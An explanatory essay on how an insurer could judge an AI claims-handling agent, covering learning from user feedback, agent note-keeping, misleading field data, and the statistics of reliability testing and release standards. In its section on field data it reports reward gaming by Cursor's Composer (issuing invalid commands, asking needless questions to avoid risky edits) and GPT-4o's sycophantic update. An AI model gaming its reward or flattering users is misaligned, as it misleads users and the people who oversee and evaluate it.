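Training pushes the model to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%, and otherwise to show nothing. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions was therefore almost the same as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so programmers gained mainly from seeing fewer bad suggestions.

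The signal from users can be crude. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method that counts a suggestion as rejected if the user does not press Tab within ten seconds.

The algorithm also needs data from the model it is currently training. Once the weights change, the old logs record how users responded to a different model, so Cursor has to release each new version to collect new data. Each cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab.

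In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a five-hour cycle for updating Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Cursor collects billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from user interactions, turns them into rewards and updates the model's weights. It then runs the new version on its test suites and releases it if it finds no significant regression. In an A/B test, Cursor gave different users different versions of Composer 1.5. Edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and the company gives no sample sizes or margins of error.

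All of Cursor's users can benefit from each update, but only a vendor with enormous traffic can work this way. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. At 10,000 claims a month, the insurer would need over 3,000 years to match one day of that traffic.

### The agent keeps notes

The fourth route leaves the model unchanged, and a new note can take effect with the next claim.

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) had AI agents attempt 97 simulated bank customer-service tasks four times each, keeping notes on their failures. All three researchers work for The Memory Company, which makes the note-keeping system they used. After a failure, the agent received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a rule from it. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 26 tasks on the first attempt and 48 on the fourth. Without notes, its success rate stayed at about 25%. Mistral Large, a weaker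 model, improved from 9 tasks to 23. When it was told only whether it had succeeded, it improved from 5 to 14.

The conditions were favourable because the same tasks were repeated and the feedback was always right. Claude still failed about half the tasks on the fourth attempt, despite having received the correct actions after each failure.

Each model also did better when it read notes the other had written. An insurer that owned its agent's notes might therefore keep much of their value when it changed vendors.

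Notes can make an agent worse when the tasks do not repeat. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two note-keeping methods on web-browsing tasks, mostly with GPT-5-mini. In the usual test order, which puts easier tasks first, the better method raised the agent's success rate by 1.5 percentage points, which could be luck. When the researchers shuffled the tasks, its success rate fell to 4.5 points below that of an agent without notes. An insurer's claims do not arrive in order of difficulty either. GPT-5-mini is a small model by current standards, so stronger agents may do better.

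Some of the harm came from bad notes that the agent kept reusing. When a map website was slow to load, the agent estimated the distance with a formula for the shortest line between two points on a globe. This occasionally gave the right answer, so the agent saved the formula in its notes and used it more and more. Giving the agent better information when it wrote its notes recovered only 31% of the lost performance.

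A correct note can also cause mistakes when an agent applies it to the wrong kind of task. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, ran an agent through 27 sequences of code-repair tasks. Keeping separate notes for each kind of task, and testing them before storing them, raised average performance by 0.055 over never updating the notes and by 0.063 over keeping one shared set. The shared set was therefore slightly worse than no updating. Similarly, a correct note about the excess on storm claims could lead to mistakes on motor claims.

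One remedy is to hold a note back until enough cases support it. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) does this for a safety filter that allows or refuses an agent's actions. It counts the cases that support and contradict each general rule, and uses the rule only if a cautious estimate of its accuracy is high enough. For a rule that has been right in its only case, a 5% lower limit on its accuracy is 22%, rising to 87% after 20 successes and no failures. In simulated use, the method still worked well when 20% of the user reports were wrong.

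These fixes are promising, but the technique they improve is weak. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that current agents cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments and repeat the same errors.

### The case for experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025), two pioneers of reinforcement learning, argue that experience will drive further progress in AI. AI has learned mainly from what people have written, they say, but developers have used up or will soon use up most of the best material, and imitation cannot take a system far beyond human knowledge. They conclude that agents will have to learn from data they generate themselves, by acting and observing the results. They expect the amount of this data eventually to far exceed the amount of human data.

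Much of their argument depends on where the reward comes from. If an expert scores an action before anyone knows its consequences, the agent cannot discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. They therefore prefer rewards based on real outcomes, such as exam results for a tutoring agent. For the insurer, this would mean scoring a refused claim by whether the refusal survives an appeal, rather than by a claims handler's opinion of it.

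Silver and Sutton may well be right about the field, but the systems in their best examples learned without customers. AlphaProof, a mathematics system, started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker. Earlier systems mastered chess and Go by playing against themselves. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that these methods did not carry over from simulators to open-ended problems. An insurer has no proof checker, and its closest substitute is a file of closed claims with known outcomes. Silver and Sutton also point out that real consequences take time to appear. An appeal might take months, and by then the vendor could have replaced the version that refused the claim.

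### How field data mislead

Most errors never reach the developer. NVIDIA's assistant handled about 2,000 queries a week, so the 495 complaints covered roughly 2% of them, but that doesn't mean the other 98% were answered correctly. Shukla and colleagues found that users reported bad answers more readily than good ones, mostly without giving a reason, and that some blamed the wrong cause. Lopsided reporting would cost the insurer more, because a customer who is paid too little may complain, but one who is paid too much probably won't. If engineers fixed only what customers complained about, the agent could overpay by more and more while complaints fell.

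Logs also record only what the system did. If the agent refuses a claim, the log does not show what another request for documents would have turned up. Cursor ran into two versions of this problem. It had been discarding cases in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because the reward had no penalty for code it never wrote. The share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply if Cursor had not noticed and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model can exploit its reward less easily with real users than in a simulation, but Cursor still needed its own monitoring to catch this case.

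User approval is a poor substitute for correctness. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers trained a chatbot to attract more "Love" reactions and tested three versions on at least a million prompts each. The version trained most strongly to attract these reactions received 28% more of them than the baseline, but it also began to end conversations unnecessarily.

*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) shows that users also adjust their requests to what a model has done before, so a new version can score better in an A/B test only because users have stopped asking it for things it does badly. A better model can also score worse at first when users need time to discover what it can do.

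A fix for one problem can cause another. When Airbnb trained its reply model only on the answers staff strongly preferred, helpfulness rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but the citation score fell from 0.123 to 0.109. Keeping only those answers that staff had also used raised the citation score to 0.137 but erased most of the gain in helpfulness. After any change, the system therefore needs re-testing on work it already did well.

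### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Several of these problems occurred together when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please users. Besides flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably increased sycophancy further because they can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

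The update's scores on existing test sets generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It launched the update anyway because of the positive user results, a decision it later called wrong.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem and changed the model's instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Real use exposed the fault within days, as supporters of early release would expect. But the A/B test was also real use, and it had favored the update because it measured whether people liked the answers. An insurer that rewarded its agent for customer satisfaction would run the same risk, since customers tend to be happier when their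 claims are paid.

### When every change looks like an improvement

Vendors often test all their possible fixes on the same cases, which can make a useless fix look effective. Suppose a vendor uses 400 old claims, and each fix it tries changes the result on 20 of them, with each result as likely to become right as wrong. Each fix has about a 6% chance of a net gain of eight or more correct claims, enough to make a 12% error rate appear to fall to 10% or lower. If the vendor tries eight such fixes and keeps the best, the chance of an apparent gain that large rises to about 38%. Over ten rounds of eight fixes, the chance of seeing at least one such gain is about 99%.

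*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) identifies a further problem with reusing the same test cases. Each new proposal builds on changes that scored well before, so the system gradually adapts to the quirks of those 400 claims. Standard corrections allow for choosing among many candidates and testing over many rounds, but not for this adaptation, because they assume that nobody used the test results to design the next change.

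Their method, called REUSE, keeps the test set hidden. Whoever proposes the changes learns only which one, if any, the test accepted, and never sees a score or a failed case. There are only so many possible sequences of these decisions, and the method divides one overall error allowance, α, among all of them. In round t, after p accepted changes and with K candidates per round, each candidate's share is:

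δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹]

C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways the p acceptances could have fallen among the earlier rounds. REUSE then uses only the test cases on which the old and new versions differ, and calculates the probability that a fair coin would give the new version at least as many wins as it got. It accepts the change if that probability is below a set part of δ, and uses the rest of δ for a lower bound on the size of the improvement. With probability at least 1 − α, every accepted change is a real improvement, and the system's total improvement is at least the sum of the lower bounds, counting any negative bound as zero.

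The required evidence grows quickly. With α = 5%, eight candidates per round and half of δ going to the acceptance test, a change that alters 20 results in the first round must improve at least 18 of them. By the tenth round, after two acceptances, improving all 20 would not be enough, and the change would need to improve 30 out of 30. The insurer could use a set of 400 claims to certify only a few changes before it needed new claims.

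Sun and colleagues tested the method on a program that classifies types of forest. A language model proposed up to eight changes a round for 200 rounds, and the researchers repeated the process 30 times with test sets of 2,000 examples. Always keeping the top scorer led to 75 false acceptances, about 19% of all its acceptances, while REUSE had none. The final programs were about equally good on fresh data, with gains of 7.04 and 7.02 percentage points. However, the false acceptances made the total improvement look 0.43 points larger than it was, compared with 0.05 points for REUSE. This overstatement matters more to a buyer, who has to rely on the reported score, than to a vendor who only wants a better product.

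The guarantee also fails if anyone studies the hidden cases, even if only to fix the agent.

### What can be learned before release

The agent can learn much of what it needs from past records, as Airbnb's results suggest. Running the agent on closed claims (replay) would probably have revealed the missing excess, because each file shows what the insurer eventually paid.

Simulation can fill gaps in the records. For a property company's assistant, Husain and the company's team listed its features, the situations it might face and the types of customer, then had a language model write requests for the combinations. They based the requests on real listings and checked that each one produced the intended situation, such as a search with no results. The insurer could create rare flood claims in the same way. Husain advises using the model to write only the requests, not the expected answers,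 because its answers would contain its own mistakes.

Paid testers can notice faults that no score measures, as some of OpenAI's did, but this helps only if someone has the authority to act on their doubts.

Other lessons depend on real users. Cursor finds it much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer. OpenAI says it came to recognise how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. Some knowledge is easiest to capture during the work. When Airbnb's staff noted missing information during a conversation, reviewers agreed with them 76.5% of the time, compared with 63.9% when staff noted it afterwards.

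Even these lessons can be learned while people supervise the system, as Waymo's early ones were. Airbnb collected its 5,000 live cases while its support staff decided what to send to each customer.

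## How much experience a reliability claim needs

The insurer needs to know how many test cases it takes to support a given claim about the agent's reliability, whether the cases come from old files or from supervised live work. The calculation is short when the agent makes few or no mistakes.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the agent handles each claim correctly with probability p. If the claims are independent of one another, the chance that it gets n in a row right is pⁿ. An agent that is only 95% reliable gets 59 in a row right less than 5% of the time, so an insurer that sees 59 clean results can claim at least 95% reliability with 95% confidence. In general, it needs the smallest n for which

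pⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(p). For high reliability, the minimum n is about 3 divided by the claimed failure rate, so claiming a failure rate of 1% requires about 300 cases, and claiming 0.1% requires about 3,000.

If the agent makes k mistakes, the insurer adds up the chances of every result at least that good, and needs the smallest n for which the total is at most 5%:

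Σ C(n, i) × (1 − p)ⁱ × pⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

C(n, i) is the number of ways that i mistakes can fall among n cases.

| Reliability claimed, with 95% confidence | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |

An insurer that could accept 100 mishandled claims a month, or 1%, would need the system to handle 299 test claims without an error. A day's worth of old files would supply that many. If the insurer could accept only 10 a month, it would need about 3,000 test claims handled without an error, and someone would have to establish the right answer to each.

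The same formula gives a lower confidence bound, which is the lowest reliability still compatible with the results at the chosen confidence. If the agent gets ten out of ten claims right, the bound is 74%. For the agent that mishandled 48 of 400 claims, it is about 85%. The second agent has a lower score but a higher bound because the insurer has seen it handle far more claims.

The number of runs needed depends heavily on the chosen confidence level. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies this method to learned control policies, uses 90% confidence. At that level, showing a failure rate of at most 5% takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, or 105 with two. At 50% confidence, which carmakers sometimes use for components, 14 failure-free runs would be enough.

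A zero-failure test also rejects many good agents. An agent that is 99.5% reliable makes half as many mistakes as one that is 99% reliable, but it would handle 299 claims without a mistake only 22% of the time. Even a 99.9% reliable agent would fail the test about one time in four. With 628 claims and two mistakes allowed, the 99.9% agent passes 97% of the time, and the test is just as strict on an agent that falls short of 99%. An insurer that can run the longer test should probably choose it.

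*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability as the probability of no failure over the next n tasks drawn from the intended use. People easily confuse this with reliability on a single task. An agent that is 99% reliable on a single claim has only a 37% chance of handling 100 claims without a mistake.

Choosing between two similar agents can take more cases than checking one against a fixed standard. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) examined how many runs it takes to certify the best of several actions for recovering from an agent's failure. When the best action led by 40 percentage points, 128 runs per action were enough to certify it 97.9% of the time. When it led by six points, 512 runs per action were enough less than 0.1% of the time. The method is cautious, and more sensitive tests would need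 fewer runs, but a lead of a few points on 100 claims is still a poor reason to pick a vendor.

### Failures too rare to test for

The amount of testing needed becomes impractical when failures have to be very rare. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the zero-failure rule to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car's death rate is no higher, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years. Waymo, its successor, had recorded 271 million driverless miles by June 2026.

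The 275 million miles are a minimum, enough only if nobody dies. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the developer would need to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match human drivers on injuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot show in advance that the cars are safe enough, at least for deaths and injuries, and that developers need other kinds of evidence too.

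Software engineers had reached a similar conclusion in 1993. Aircraft makers were working to a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) noted in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even a system that just met this requirement would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

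They also derived a simple rule for what a clean record is worth. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. An agent that has handled 300 claims without a mistake has roughly an even chance of getting the next 300 right. An observer would need to see a program run for a billion hours without failure before giving it an even chance of lasting another billion.

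Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure. Finding and fixing faults does not make the testing practical. Butler and Finelli projected the improvement in six experimental programs and calculated that the last fault that needed fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

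Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that act rarely but can be tested quickly. If a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, about 16 days of testing could show that it meets the aircraft standard. The insurer's position is closer to this, since an agent can work through old claims much faster than customers file new ones. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then whether the test set-up is realistic and whether the results are marked correctly. They also denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on the reliability anyone can show, since that depends on the system and the evidence available.

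Analysing a program's code can reduce the amount of testing needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that sampling alone needs about three billion failure-free runs to show a failure rate of one in a billion, and reduces this number by concentrating the sampling on inputs where analysis cannot settle whether the program fails. Nobody can yet analyse a large language model this way, so it is more practical to design the surrounding process so that it does not depend on extreme reliability. British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed separate safety mechanisms. An insurer can similarly use ordinary software to cap what the agent may pay. It then only has to show that the cap works, instead of showing that the agent will almost never make a million-pound mistake.

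### What breaks the simple sum

The table is correct only if the cases are independent, resemble the real work and are marked accurately, and if the insurer decides in advance when to stop testing. Office tests can easily violate all four conditions.

**Related cases.** If 50 of the 299 claims came from the same storm, they may depend on the same policy clause, so the agent could get them all right or all wrong. They would then count as far fewer than 50 independent claims. A standard approximation divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the size of each group and r is the correlation within it. With a correlation of 0.2, 300 claims in groups of ten are equivalent to about 107 independent claims. Finding no errors would then support a reliability figure of about 97% instead of 99%.

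**Unrepresentative cases.** Suppose the agent gets 99.9% of motor claims right but only 90% of flood claims. If flood claims make up 10% of the real work and motor claims the rest, its overall error rate is 1.09%, slightly above the 1% that the 99% reliability claim allows. But if flood claims make up only 1% of the test, its error rate there is about 0.2%, and it has a 55% chance of passing by handling 299 claims without a mistake. The insurer thought an unacceptable agent had less than a 5% chance of passing.

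**Wrongly marked outcomes.** The formula counts only the failures that markers notice. If they miss one mistake in five, the insurer needs 373 insurance claims with no noticed mistakes, instead of 299, to support a claim of 99% reliability. If they miss half, it needs 598. Markers can also reject correct decisions, which makes a good agent look worse than it is. Checking more insurance claims does not reveal either problem, because the same markers check the extra ones.

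**Stopping when results look good.** An insurer might test 299 claims, find one mistake, continue to 473, find a second and continue to 628, planning to stop as soon as the results match an entry in the table. An agent with exactly 99% reliability has about a 5% chance of passing at any single entry, but about a 9% chance over these three attempts, and more if the insurer allows further attempts. The insurer therefore has to pick one entry before testing or use a method that allows for early stopping. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) includes a stopping rule that cuts the cost of testing by about half without weakening its guarantee. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses bounds that remain valid whenever the tester stops, but they require modestly more runs.

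### Starting from what one can defend

The zero-failure rule ignores everything the insurer knew before the test. It also does not give the probability that the agent is good enough. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that 95% confidence in the classical sense means a system worse than the claim would have had at most a 5% chance of finishing the test without a failure. Whether an agent that did so is probably good enough depends on how common bad agents are.

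Bayesian inference deals with this by starting from a prior, which assigns probabilities to all possible failure rates, and updating it as results come in. But nobody can justify a complete prior. An insurer might be able to defend the statement "we are 90% sure that the agent makes at most one mistake in 1,000 claims", but it couldn't justify saying how likely a rate of 0.03% is compared with 0.04%. Statisticians usually choose a mathematically convenient curve for the full prior. When failures are rare, the test results do little to correct the curve, so its shape can determine the result.

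In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs they can defend. They then consider every prior consistent with those beliefs and report the lowest confidence that any of these priors would give after the test.

For a test without failures, the lowest value is easy to find. Let θ be the assessor's confidence that the system meets a target failure rate ε, and let b be the higher failure rate that the assessor wants to rule out. If the system meets the target, the most pessimistic assumption is that it only just does, since this makes a clean run as unlikely as possible. If it misses the target, the most pessimistic assumption is that its failure rate is a hair above b, since an unacceptable system is most likely to have a clean run when it is barely unacceptable. After n clean cases, the confidence that the failure rate is no higher than b is at least

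θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to the question from *Driving to Safety*. The engineers aimed for a car 100 times safer than a human driver, and the claim to be shown was that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. The table also includes the insurer's case, where the target is one mistake in 1,000 and the claim is 99% reliability.

| | Miles without a death | Claims without a mistake |
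|---|---|---|
| 90% sure beforehand that the system meets its target | 69 million | 83 |
| Zero-failure rule | 275 million | 299 |
| 10% sure beforehand | 476 million | 569 |

Good prior evidence can therefore cut the amount of testing needed by about three-quarters, while weak prior evidence can nearly double it. The reduction is justified only if the 90% is. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that figure on how many similar systems, developed and checked in a similar way, met their targets. They also suggest giving a car a simple safety monitor that does not use machine learning, because engineers can verify it with conventional methods. The insurer's equivalent might be a fixed rule that blocks any payment above the policy limit. A vendor's assurance that the agent rarely makes mistakes would not justify 90%.

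The method never supports a conclusion stronger than the target. If the insurer can only defend a belief about a rate of one mistake in 1,000, it can't use the method to conclude that the rate is one in 2,000, however many claims the system handles without a mistake.

A single failure greatly increases the experience needed. With one death on record, Zhao and colleagues calculate that it would take 3.9 billion miles to support a rate of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, even with 90% prior confidence. An ordinary Bayesian calculation that treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand requires 1.15 billion. The gap arises because the failure changes the worst case. The assessor said only that the rate was at or below the target, which allows for a system that practically never fails. Such a system would be very unlikely to produce the observed death, so the death counts heavily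 in favour of the alternative, that the rate is above the target.

The amount of experience needed can also depend on the type of failure. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a car's safety monitor, which can raise a false alarm or miss a danger. They calculated how many more correct decisions the monitor needed to regain 95% confidence after one failure. In one scenario, it needed about 1,000 times as many when the analysis distinguished the two types of failure as when it lumped them together. Under weaker prior beliefs, no number was enough. An insurer should therefore record whether each mistake was a wrong payment or a wrong refusal, since a log that lists only "errors" could make a calculation meant to be cautious too optimistic.

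The worst-case prior also depends on the claim. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show that the worst-case prior for "no failures in the next 1,000 cases" differs from the one for "a failure rate below 1%". An assessor who reuses one claim's worst-case prior for the other therefore cannot call the result cautious.

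### How successes can lower confidence

All these formulas still treat the cases as independent. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) found that when the assessor has some doubt that the cases are independent, a long run of successes can eventually reduce confidence in the system.

Suppose the insurer is 90% sure that the agent meets its target of one mistake in 1,000, but also has a 2% doubt that the results are related to one another. In the worst case, "related" means that they all come out the same way. The agent might fail only on a kind of claim that the test happens to exclude, or the markers might be unable to see its mistakes. A run of successes would then continue for as long as anyone cared to test. If d is the size of the doubt, the formula becomes

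θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ − d)(1 − b)ⁿ + d(1 − b)]

The last term does not shrink as n grows, but (1 − ε)ⁿ does, because even an agent that meets its target should eventually make a mistake. For the insurer, the guaranteed confidence in 99% reliability starts at 90% and climbs to almost 97% after about 360 clean claims. It then falls to 94% at 1,000 and 69% at 3,000. A good agent would be expected to make about three mistakes in 3,000 claims, so seeing none begins to suggest that the test is faulty.

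Testing may achieve nothing if the prior evidence is weaker. If the doubt were 10% instead of 2%, the guaranteed confidence would never rise noticeably above the 90% the insurer started with. Salako and Zhao call such testing futile and advise assessors to gather stronger evidence before testing.

These are worst-case figures. Confidence falls towards zero only if the assessor has some doubt about independence and also rules out the possibility that the system is perfect. Salako and Zhao's other example is a simple nuclear shutdown system that may contain no faults at all. A perfect system could produce an endless run of successes, so confidence keeps rising up to a ceiling. Nobody could reasonably believe that a language model reading insurance claims might be perfect.

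A few failures can help support a reliability claim. If the agent makes an isolated mistake and then carries on correctly, this rules out the possibility that every result was bound to be the same, and with enough further successes confidence can approach certainty. The insurer could get some of the same reassurance with less effort by adding a few deliberately wrong decisions to those the markers review. If the markers catch them, undetected mistakes become a less likely explanation for a perfect score. The insurer would still need to check that the test includes the difficult claims.

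### After an update

Everything so far concerns one fixed version in one setting. When the vendor releases a new version, the insurer has to decide how much of the old evidence still counts.

A history of improvement is not enough to show that the latest version is reliable. Zhao and colleagues point out that a projection from the trend would miss a bad update until it caused a failure. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time and see no failure arise from the fix.

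Zhao and colleagues extended the conservative method to cases where a new version replaces a tested one. Suppose version A of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. The developer then replaces A with version B, which the developer believes is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many more miles without a death B needs to support the same claim. The last column gives the result for the insurer's agent, after 83 clean claims with its first version.

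| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death | Further claims without a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million | 24 |
| 80% | about 170 million | 218 |

A developer that is 80% sure its new car (version B) is no worse than its old one (version A) must test B about two and a half times as long as A, because the two versions start from different beliefs. A needed only 69 million miles because the developer could defend 90% confidence that it was 100 times safer than a human driver. For B, the developer offers only a comparison with A. In the worst case, the remaining 20% is the probability that A was almost perfect and B is just worse than a human driver, and A's clean record is no evidence against that. Beyond a certain point, more driving by A can even weaken the case for B, because it makes an almost perfect A more plausible.

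The figures also assume that neither version causes a death, that each has a constant risk per mile, and that each mile is independent of the others. If a developer could directly defend the original 90% belief for version B, it could assess that version from scratch and would need only 69 million miles.

It is hard to justify 99% confidence in an update. Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that a development method will succeed again after n successes in n attempts at (n + 1)/(n + 2), for someone who began with no opinion. If a vendor's last ten updates all left the agent no worse, the chance for the next one would be 11/12, or about 92%. At that level, the insurer would need 129 further clean claims, still more than the first version needed. To reach 99%, the vendor would need 98 good updates in a row. For a modest target like 99% reliability, it is probably simpler to test each new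 version from the beginning, because running a few hundred old claims costs far less than driving 170 million miles.

### In a new setting

Evidence can also lose value when the system stays the same but its work changes. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a numerical example of a self-driving car that has operated in a city through autumn and winter and will now operate there in spring and summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the paper assumes 90% confidence that the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter. It also assumes 80% confidence, for each season separately, that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. The goal is to show that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000.

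With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter evidence, the guaranteed confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%, as much as about 120 more summer scenarios would. Roughly eight cases from the old setting (winter) therefore count as much as one from the new setting (summer). Further winter driving adds less and less, and the prior beliefs limit how much confidence it can provide. The example covers only a change of setting with the software held fixed, and leaves software updates to future work. The eight-to-one ratio depends on the assumptions, so it doesn't apply directly to insurance claims.

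The direction of the change matters too. The car moved from a harder season to an easier one, which is why 90% confidence was defensible. If the insurer had tested its agent on disputed flood damage and wanted to use it on small motor claims, it might be able to make the same argument, provided the motor claims raised no problems of their own. Most organisations expand from easy cases to hard ones. An insurer with 1,000 clean motor claims should count its flood claims from zero.

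## Setting the release standard before testing

The number of test claims an insurer needs depends on the reliability it wants to show. No formula can determine how reliable the system should be, so the insurer has to decide based on what mistakes cost and how often its claims handlers already make them. It should put the required reliability in a release standard, which lists the conditions a system must meet before it does real work, and finish the standard before testing begins.

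### Defining the job and its failures

The insurer first has to define the agent's job, because "handling claims" is too vague to test. It might specify that the agent handles home and motor claims of up to $25,000 with no injuries, and can pay, refuse or ask for documents without a person's approval. The insurer would also name the fixed version being tested.

Next, the insurer defines a correct result. For a payment, that could be the right amount, sent to the right person, under the policy in force on the day of the loss. Experienced claims handlers will disagree about some claims, so the insurer needs a rule for scoring those. It also needs a rule for claims that the agent hands over to a person. Otherwise the agent could reach almost any accuracy by handing over every difficult claim, and the insurer would save very little.

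*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to state why they are testing and define exactly what they are measuring before they start. This guidance from nine countries and the European Union covers automated tests of models, but the advice applies equally to agents. Singapore AISI adds that evaluators should check the order of an agent's steps only if it has to follow a fixed procedure, since an agent that chooses its own route may reach the right result another way. The insurer should therefore write down any compulsory steps, such as confirming that the policy is in force before paying.

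The insurer then ranks the possible failures by severity, which depends partly on whether anyone can correct them. When Microsoft tested its smart glasses for blind children, users could correct a missed face by looking up, but they were much more confused when the glasses identified someone who had already left. The developers therefore concentrated on the second kind of error. Similarly, a customer can deal with an unnecessary request for a document, but the insurer may never recover $20,000 that the agent sent to a stranger.

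An average score is the wrong measure for the worst failures. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, recommends "hard gates", conditions a system must meet however well it scores overall. It describes Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies with 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95% safe responses. A chatbot could give 80 unsafe answers and still reach that mark. Even one high-stakes failure, such as harmful specialised advice, therefore requires investigation and a fix, whatever the overall score.

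### Measuring the people now doing the work

The insurer measures the agent against its claims handlers. IMDA considers it reasonable to expect an application that replaces human work to do that work at least as well. The insurer's files show what the claims handlers decided, but not how often those decisions were right.

To find out, the insurer could draw a random sample of closed claims, hide the original decisions and ask two senior claims handlers to decide each claim independently, with a third settling any disagreement. It would then mark the original decisions and the agent's against the handlers' answers. The markers should not know which decisions came from the agent, since they may be stricter with a machine or more forgiving of a colleague.

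The International Network says that human baselines should be statistically robust. If the insurer finds 16 mistakes in 400 human decisions, its best estimate of the human error rate is 4%, but the true rate could be from about 2.5% to 6.4%. An agent with a 6% error rate might then be no worse than the people it would replace.

Sometimes a simpler system is a better comparison than people. *The ML Test Score*, a scheme by Breck, Cai and colleagues that Google published in 2017, recommends regular comparison with a very simple model. For the insurer, this could be ordinary software that pays small claims by fixed rules. If the software does as well as the agent on those claims, the insurer may not need the agent for them.

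### What the errors cost

Suppose the insurer measures an error rate of 4% for its claims handlers and 6% for the agent. On 10,000 claims a month, the agent makes 200 more errors. If each error costs $40, the extra errors cost $8,000 a month. The agent saves $3 a claim, or $30,000 a month, so the insurer gains $22,000 a month despite the agent's lower accuracy.

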